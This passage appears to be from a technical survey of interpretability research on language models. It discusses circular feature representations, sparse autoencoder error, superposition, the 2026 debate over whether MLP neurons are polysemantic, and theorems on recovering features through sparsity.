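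A circle might be a by-product that the network never uses, so Engels and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the circles but got only 8 and 10 right. They then trained a linear probe to place each activation vector on a circle, with the days or months at equal angles. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the vector's position on the circle to Thursday's and replaced everything else in the vector with the average over all prompts. This removed any other record of the day that the model could have used instead. In early layers, the edit changed the answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole activation vector from a Thursday prompt. When they set the position to points across the circle's plane,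 Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

The model therefore uses the plane, but each feature could still be a single number. There could be seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, whose directions happen to lie in a plane at roughly equal angles. This description and the circular one differ in what they imply about positions between the days. Olah, at Anthropic, suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found some sign of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

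Later work on Llama 3.1 8B weakens that evidence. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activation vectors around the day circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The time of day shifted the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as the time of day did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

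Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". Greater uncertainty moved the vector inwards along one day's spoke, rather than around the circle towards the other day. Seven one-dimensional features, each with its own intensity, would produce roughly this pattern. The result may not carry over to features such as colour and temperature, which are continuous, unlike days.

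Llama 3.1 8B also does not seem to use its circular representation of the months to do calendar arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model works out "six months after August" by adding six and eight to get fourteen, then converting fourteen into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model printed either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases. They could not detect the circle of months at the final token until several layers after the addition.

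This is consistent with the earlier intervention, which edited the model's representation of the starting day or month before the model computed the sum. But it does not support the claim that each feature needs only one number, because the model represents the sum on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and a position on a circle generally takes two numbers.

### Covering a curve with many latents

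Researchers have also reported shapes other than circles. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that ages, temperatures and colours lie along curved lines or surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, and that moving a vector from one value to another changes the output smoothly. This smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes for the days when they steered close to the output.

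If these curves are real features, additive decomposition can survive in a more general form:

$$x = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i) + e$$

Here $m_i$ is a position on the $i$th curve or surface, and $f_i$ maps that position to a vector. The ordinary formula is the special case where every $f_i(m_i)$ is a number times a fixed direction.

A defender of SAEs can reply that a dictionary does not need curved parts, because many straight directions can tile a curve, with each latent covering a short stretch. The L1 penalty encourages this tiling. For points on a unit circle and a dictionary of evenly spaced unit vectors, a point on one of the directions needs a total activation of 1. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs $1/\cos(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the angle between them. This is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so extra latents lower the penalty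 by smaller and smaller amounts.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained SAEs on such a circle. The circle took up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling. They worried that an SAE might spend its latents on a few common curves instead of learning rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. However, when they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling early. They could not say which case real language models resemble. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found do vary in length, which is weak evidence for the second case.

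In practice, SAEs tile curves untidily. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The number of latents needed to rebuild each curve was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, and the latents overlapped and partly duplicated one another. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

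The tiling reply therefore protects reconstruction but weakens interpretation. A latent that covers part of a curve can have an accurate but incomplete label, and a researcher who reads latents one at a time will not see the variable that the network uses. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several disappointing results, including the poor effects of steering with single latents and the differences between dictionaries from separate training runs. The explanation meets Lakatos's demand for new predictions to some extent, because it implies that latents on the same curve should systematically fire together or exclude one another. When Bhalla and colleagues searched for such patterns, they recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and also found a group for imprecise measurement in scientific text that they had not been looking for.

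### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

Coverage is the easiest of the claims to doubt, because no SAE reconstructs activation vectors exactly. The share of variance left unexplained varies widely between SAEs. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), small dictionaries with 9,216 active latents left 36.7% unexplained on Gemma 3 1B, while the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed left less than 15%.

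Part of the remainder may be the long tail of rare features that Bricken and colleagues suspected. In a 2024 note, Olah pointed out that an SAE with 13 million latents had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred that there might be at least a hundred times as many features as latents, and compared the missing ones to dark matter. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the error fell towards a constant above zero as dictionaries grew. Error due only to rare features should keep shrinking, so this suggests that some of it has another cause.

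Engels, Smith and Tegmark investigated this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE they fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error. Any linear features the SAE failed to learn still contribute to the activation vector, so a linear map should recover part of their contribution. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the unexplained part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed. New SAEs trained on the unexplained part reconstructed it badly and produced less interpretable latents. Leaving it out worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it is not just noise that the network ignores.

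The persistent error could come from an encoder that picks the wrong latents rather than from nonlinear features. To test this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input, which reduced the persistent error only slightly. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the dictionary itself might be. In either case, larger dictionaries of the same kind do not seem to be enough for full coverage.

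The two papers from autumn 2023 also measured what the SAE failed to capture by splicing it into the network, so that $\hat{x}$ replaced $x$. Bushnaq argued in 2024 that the usual way of reporting such tests understates the damage. Researchers often compare the SAE with setting the activation vector to zero, which ruins the network. Suppose zeroing raises the loss (the average prediction error per token) from 2 to 13, and the SAE raises it to 3. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 units that zeroing added, or 91%, but a rise from 2 to 3 is still very large for a language model.

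Bushnaq preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. By this measure, splicing one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents. He considered these estimates rough because many papers did not report enough information to calculate them.

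More recent figures suggest less damage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that splicing a standard SAE into each of nine models raised the loss by 0.080 (Gemma 2 9B) to 0.238 (Pythia-6.9B). Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose by 0.089, from 2.725. Some of the damage came from a single direction, the largest principal component. Letting that component bypass the SAE reduced the rise in every model and almost halved it in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.115 to 0.065.

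Converting these figures into compute takes some guesswork. On the Chinchilla scaling curves that Bushnaq used, the part of the loss that more training can remove falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15. If that part is 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B on the test text, a rise of 0.089 is equivalent to training with about 57% of the compute, and if it is 0.3, with about 18%. So the newer SAEs may well do better than Bushnaq's estimate, but the drop in performance is still substantial, and it comes from splicing in an SAE at only one layer. Researchers who want to trace a computation through several layers have to splice in several SAEs, and the errors can build up.

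### Which of the claims an SAE needs

The decoder ties an SAE to additive decomposition, whatever encoder or penalty researchers choose.

The detectors in a standard encoder rely on features being readable, but researchers can replace the encoder with a search and keep the dictionary, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark did. Researchers need each feature to be described by one number if they want to treat each latent as a candidate for a whole feature, as they usually do when labeling and testing latents. Reconstruction doesn't require this, because several latents can cover different parts of a curve.

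Whether an SAE needs coverage depends on what it is used for. The weak reading of linearity is enough for finding and editing an Arabic-script feature. But a researcher who wants to infer from an inactive latent that the model is not representing something, such as an intention to deceive, needs to know that the dictionary has not missed another representation of it.

In a 2024 note, Olah was unusually explicit about which claims he would give up. He expected most interpretability work to adapt with little change if multidimensional features exist, but if representations are not linear in the mathematical sense, "it's back to the drawing board". In Lakatos's terms, this comes close to putting additivity in the hard core and the claim that each feature has a single numerical value in the protective belt. The circles and curves bear on the single-value claim but do not refute additivity.

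Some direct evidence against additivity comes from small recurrent networks. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, cited by Engels, Smith and Tegmark, found "onion-like" features in these networks that no linear subspace contains. Training can therefore produce features that an SAE's decoder could not represent properly, though how often this happens in large language models remains an open question.

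## Superposition

A network stores features in superposition when it represents more of them than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. Additive decomposition is a claim only about how features combine, so it could hold without superposition.

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and researchers introduced superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. People sometimes conflate the two.

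### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Shi and colleagues' survey gives a simple example of polysemanticity without superposition. In it, a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

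*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways this can happen. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

A neuron might respond to $x + y$. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find that the neuron fires when either is large, and might call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. A network could also represent features nonlinearly, or memorise data in something like a table of bits. A reader commented on the post that the neuron's concept may also be unfamiliar to the researcher. For example, a neuron that tracks entropy would fire both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see two unrelated triggers.

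The post still attributes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity to superposition. The remedy depends on the cause. If features are merely rotated, researchers need a new set of axes, with no more directions than the layer has neurons. They need a larger dictionary only if there are more features than neurons.

### How many directions fit

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Two random unit vectors have a dot product, or overlap, that averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. By a standard bound, the space can hold at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions with every pairwise overlap below $\varepsilon$. In 4,096 dimensions, about four million directions can all lie within 7 degrees of perpendicular to one another. Doubling the number of dimensions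 squares this figure to about 16 trillion.

Storing that many features is only useful if the network can read them. Let feature $i$ have direction $v_i$ and value $c_i$. Projecting the activation vector onto $v_i$ gives

$$v_i \cdot x = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other active features. If there are $k$ of them, each with strength 1 and a random direction, each contributes about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. Their signs are random, so the contributions partly cancel and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 64$, that is 0.125.

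A feature with a true value of 1 will therefore usually read between 0.75 and 1.25. The network also has to read inactive features as inactive. Suppose there are a million features and a reading above 0.5 counts as "on". An inactive feature crosses that threshold when its interference reaches four times the typical size, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Among a million features, this produces around 32 false alarms, compared with 64 features that are really on. If only 16 features are active, the typical interference falls to 0.0625 and false alarms practically disappear. Superposition works well only if few features are active at once, which is why the theory always includes an assumption of sparsity.

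### The toy models experiment

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would actually lead a network to store features this way. They made up the features themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to store. Each input was a list $f$ of $n$ feature values. Each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into fewer dimensions and tried to recover it:

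$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

One version had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When the features were active on every input, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features by letting directions overlap. It first arranged features in opposite pairs, with one direction the exact negative of the other, then in more complicated ways. With five features and two dimensions, it went from storing two features at right angles to spreading all five around the plane as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features by overlapping them, however sparse the features were.

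Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder recovers the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and decoding the second as zero gives an expected error of $p$. When $p = 0.01$, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01 respectively. A linear decoder can't explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

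In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved that superposition is the better strategy in a network almost identical to this one, with the ReLU replaced by an odd power, such as a cube. Storing features in perpendicular directions can then reduce the error by an amount proportional to $pd$. Storing them in overlapping directions can reduce it by an amount proportional to $pd^3$ if the features are numerous and rare enough, so the advantage of superposition grows with the square of the width $d$.

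These results show that superposition is possible and that ordinary training can produce it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. The toy network only has to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model has to compute with its features. Any positive interference also raises the toy network's loss, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that real networks probably learn to ignore small amounts.

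### Reading features and computing with them

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a much more precise theoretical estimate of how many dimensions a layer needs for its features to be readable. On the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for one fixed projection per feature to recover its value, to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every possible combination of $k$ active features out of $m$. No arrangement can do this with far fewer dimensions.

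The square comes from the worst case. In the earlier calculation, interference had random signs and partly cancelled, but a guarantee for every combination of active features must hold even when all $k$ contributions have the same sign. Each overlap therefore has to be below $\varepsilon/k$, which is 0.0078 for 64 active features and an error of 0.5. Keeping all overlaps that small among a million random directions would take roughly 800,000 dimensions, only about 20% fewer than giving each feature its own dimension.

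Language models don't need a guarantee for every combination, only for the ones that come up. For that case, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, derives a much gentler requirement. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, all $m$ readings are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}$$

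For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 9,800 dimensions for 64 active features and 2,450 for 16. Residual streams of several thousand dimensions are in this range.

The assumption of random directions is doubtful for a trained network. As Vompa notes, "Christmas" and "December" may well have similar directions. The overlap helps when they occur together, as they usually do, but causes interference in a text about Christmas in July. A network could therefore do better than the formula predicts on common combinations and worse on unusual ones.

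Garg and colleagues also found that the directions of different features don't have to be nearly perpendicular. How cleanly a feature can be read depends on the overlap between the vector that reads it and the directions that store other features. Two features can therefore be stored along very similar directions and still be read cleanly, if the vectors that read them are chosen appropriately. The usual picture of superposition, with all directions nearly perpendicular, is one solution among several.

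A decoder that searches for the best combination of features, instead of making one projection for each, needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions even in the worst case. A standard SAE encoder makes one projection per feature and adds a bias and a ReLU, which do not bring it much closer to this limit. Vompa therefore infers that a language model, working over several layers, could use features packed too densely for the encoder to read. Nobody has shown that language models do this.

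A network can store far more features than it can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers tasks such as working out, for many pairs of features, whether both are active. It proves that a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, while the number it can store grows exponentially with $n$. The limit on computation does not rule out superposition among neurons, because it is still far above $n$. For 10,000 neurons, it is around ten million, up to a constant factor.

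*The Ball and the Box* (2026) instead counts how many features a layer of fixed width can store while still letting a later unit compute with them. That number is still exponential in $d/k$, but it is sensitive to details such as the unit's bias. For conjunctions, which test whether several features are all active, putting the bias at the midpoint reduces a capacity of $m$ features to $m^{1/4}$, so a capacity of one million falls to about 32.

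Superposition also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. In the earlier example, where Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 shared two dimensions, a later neuron that reads the Arabic script direction also has a connection of strength −0.6 to each of the other two features. These extra connections serve no purpose, and researchers call them interference weights. They do little harm here, because a ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and the features seldom occur together. But they can be large, so the size of a weight alone is poor evidence that two features are related. To identify interference weights, researchers can measure how much a weight affects the output on real text, and whether the network's predictions get worse without it.

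### From polysemantic neurons to learned dictionaries

The original argument for SAEs was that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, so researchers have to replace them with a learned dictionary that has more directions than there are neurons.

In 2023 the evidence for the premise that most neurons are polysemantic looked overwhelming. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The claim that superposition is the cause was always less secure, since neurons can become polysemantic in other ways. In 2026 several groups challenged the whole argument.

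Their challenge concerns MLP neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis because the nonlinear function applied to each neuron encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it, would leave the network's behaviour more or less unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

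### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had sometimes overlooked this difference when they asked whether SAE latents made better building blocks than neurons. They often took the coordinates of the MLP block's output as the "neurons". These come after a matrix called the down projection has mixed the hidden units and sent the result to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the hidden units themselves.

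Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this difference in probability, using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the units with the highest scores as the circuit, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the difference on its own. It is complete if the difference disappears when the circuit's units are fixed at their average values and the other units are left unchanged.

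Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. This nearly closed the gap with SAEs, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the rest. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

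This is good evidence that researchers don't have to replace neurons with a learned dictionary, but weaker evidence about polysemanticity. A neuron that serves five unrelated functions can still be a reliable part of a circuit on sentences that involve only one of them, and the agreement test uses four simple sentence patterns. Arora and colleagues also compared the neurons with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but not with an SAE trained on the hidden units themselves, which is the kind Bricken and colleagues had built.

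### The car neuron and the dogs

Nick Cammarata challenged the premises directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, in the image classifier InceptionV1. A neuron that detected cars seemed to connect most strongly to a set of neurons in the next layer that detected dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons would read it back out.

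Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that "nothing reads that combination". If no later neuron recovers "car" from the dog neurons, the network isn't storing it there. Cammarata instead attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He says he knows of no other published circuit of the same shape. The argument for superposition therefore loses a famous example, though a single example could only have given it limited support.

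Cammarata's retraining experiments are more informative, because superposition and its rival predict different results. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. If the old neurons had been polysemantic because the network had too few of them, retraining it at the same size should not have helped. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, he reports that their neurons cover broader categories. For example, one neuron responds to many kinds of car where a larger network has several specialised ones.

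For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its job to neighbouring cases during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

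The gap between 90% and the low figures of 2023 is partly a difference in standards. Bricken and colleagues' rater worked blind and considered weak activations as well as strong ones. Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations, and he acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold and on what counts as one thing. Recursive generalisation makes "one thing" very flexible, because a rater could connect almost any two triggers given enough intermediate steps. Watching a neuron develop during training is a reasonable safeguard, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order, but a blind rating would be a better one.

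### Strong activations and weak ones

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of these judgements with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks (the experts). In every layer and for every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The weak activations, where neurons tend to be hardest to interpret, apparently contribute little to the model's predictions.

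They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier parts of the model had driven the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of the effect. A few had several, including a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. A simulation based on the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

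The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because the alternatives were random passages. It is easy to tell a text about Colorado from a random one, but doing so would not show whether the neuron also fires on texts about Utah. The simulation is a stricter test because it has to predict each token's activation correctly, but it covered only the range where activations are high. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of describable purposes.

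### What neurons write

Most studies of neurons look at what activates them. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, its column of the down projection, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what these vectors contribute to a model's output.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" in response to both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the topics of the prompts, and the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

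If this holds up, many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs are doing one thing in several situations. This suggests that researchers overestimated polysemanticity partly because they looked at neurons' inputs rather than their outputs. The result depends on the tool used to interpret output vectors, which Shone and Dunlap call the J-lens. Any second concept that the J-lens could not detect would have been missed.

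Shone and Dunlap also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact. Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used neurons as ready-made tools. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

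### Neurons needed per token

A description in terms of neurons could be clear but too long to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined this in 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had found.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The increase was sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, over narrower ranges of model size. Part of the increase comes from larger models having more layers, but in Gemma 3 the number needed per layer also rose, from about 780 in the smallest model,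 which has 18 layers, to 4,600 in the largest, which has 62.

The study also qualifies the figure of 92.2%, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the MLP's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons were ranked together, it needed only 12%. Some of the neurons' selectivity may also come from the router, since an expert's neurons only receive the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

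These results show that sparsity as a percentage is a poor guide to how much someone would have to read. They don't show that neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model may represent more about each token, and 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. This view makes it possible to accept much of the case for neurons without giving up superposition. Her claim concerns models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not have to compress anything in either place.

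One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Computing in superposition also takes a lot of resources, which supports her view, though the limit that Adler and Shavit proved allows far more features than neurons. Another reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into separate components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs, which fits her view provided that VPD does not miss many components or merge several into one.

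Her remaining reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If only one neuron in a hundred wrote something that no other neuron did, the stream would have to carry more features than it has dimensions. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep their meaning across layers strengthens the point, because it implies that neurons in different layers write to one shared space. A stronger case for clean neurons therefore makes superposition in the residual stream harder to avoid.

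The consequences for SAEs depend on where researchers train them. An SAE trained on MLP activations, like Bricken and colleagues', has lost much of its original justification. It was meant to separate features that the neurons mixed together, and the 2026 evidence suggests that neurons in current models mix features much less than researchers had thought. Such an SAE might still help by grouping neurons that work together, since a few hundred latents are easier to read than thousands of neurons. This different purpose doesn't require superposition, and the dictionary could have fewer latents than there are neurons. The evidence comes mostly from large, recent models, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer.

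An MLP's neurons are a direct alternative to an SAE trained on its output. The output is exactly the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, so the neurons already form a dictionary that needs no training and reconstructs the output without error. On Arora and colleagues' agreement task, this dictionary gave circuits as small as the SAE's.

The residual stream has no neurons of its own to fall back on. Researchers can still write its contents as an exact sum:

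$$x = e + \sum_{\ell} a^{(\ell)} + \sum_{n} h_n w_n$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the token itself, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the attention block in layer $\ell$, and $h_n$ and $w_n$ are the activation and output vector of each neuron in the layers so far. But this sum can have hundreds of thousands of terms, and it does not break down the attention outputs. An SAE typically uses tens or hundreds of latents, but it introduces a reconstruction error. In the figures from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, splicing an SAE into a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by 3.3%, slightly more than Tigges and colleagues' model lost when they cut weak expert activations in every layer. So the case for neurons does not weaken the argument from superposition for SAEs trained on the residual stream, as Cunningham and colleagues' were, and it does not apply to SAEs trained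 on attention outputs. The argument from superposition does not settle whether an SAE finds the directions that the network uses there, which depends on what sparsity can recover.

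## Sparsity as a route to features with one meaning

Many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activation vectors, and SAEs rely on sparsity to pick out the one that contains the network's features. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one token.
2. A dictionary that rebuilds activation vectors from a few latents at a time will therefore contain the features' directions.
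3. Each feature has one meaning, so each latent will have one too.
4. If two dictionaries reconstruct the vectors equally well, the one that uses fewer latents per token is more interpretable.

Mathematicians have proved versions of the claim that a sparse code recovers the features, under fairly strict conditions. The claims that features are sparse and that each has one meaning are empirical and could turn out to be false. The preference for sparser dictionaries does not follow from the other steps in the argument, and in some simple cases it leads to the wrong dictionary.

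Features that stand for topics are plausibly sparse, since most texts contain no Arabic script and have nothing to do with DNA. Superposition also depends on sparsity, but this argument applies only to features stored in superposition. A language model probably also tracks properties shared by many tokens, such as being a noun, and features for these would not be sparse. Inspecting an autoencoder's latents does not show whether the model's features are sparse, because training makes the latents sparse either way.

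### What the theorems require

Suppose every activation vector is exactly $x = Az$. The columns of $A$ are the feature directions, each of length one, and $z$ lists the features' values, at most $K$ of which are positive and the rest zero. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists give the same $x$. Sparsity singles out one of them if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\|Av\| \geq \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

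If the map from feature lists to vectors roughly preserves the length of every list with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, two different lists with $K$ active features always give different vectors, because their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Random feature directions very probably meet this condition if the space has enough dimensions, and for a fixed $K$ the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

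An SAE also has to learn $A$. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proved that the true dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense. Suppose every combination of $K$ features occurs in the data, with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary that meets the condition above can rebuild all the vectors exactly with fewer active latents, and any dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

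Real dictionaries are usually too small for this and reconstruct only approximately. For that case, Peng and colleagues proved that a dictionary of $m$ latents, with the right limit on active latents, recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. If the $i$th most common feature occurs in proportion to $1/i^2$, the proof guarantees that a million latents will recover only about the thousand most common features, up to a constant factor. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered many more. The proof also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

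In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved full recovery only for features so sparse that two are almost never active together, and argued that SAEs generally fail otherwise. Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty and the biases, and uses the same directions for the encoder and the decoder. In one example, the feature directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two features point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the activation vector is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

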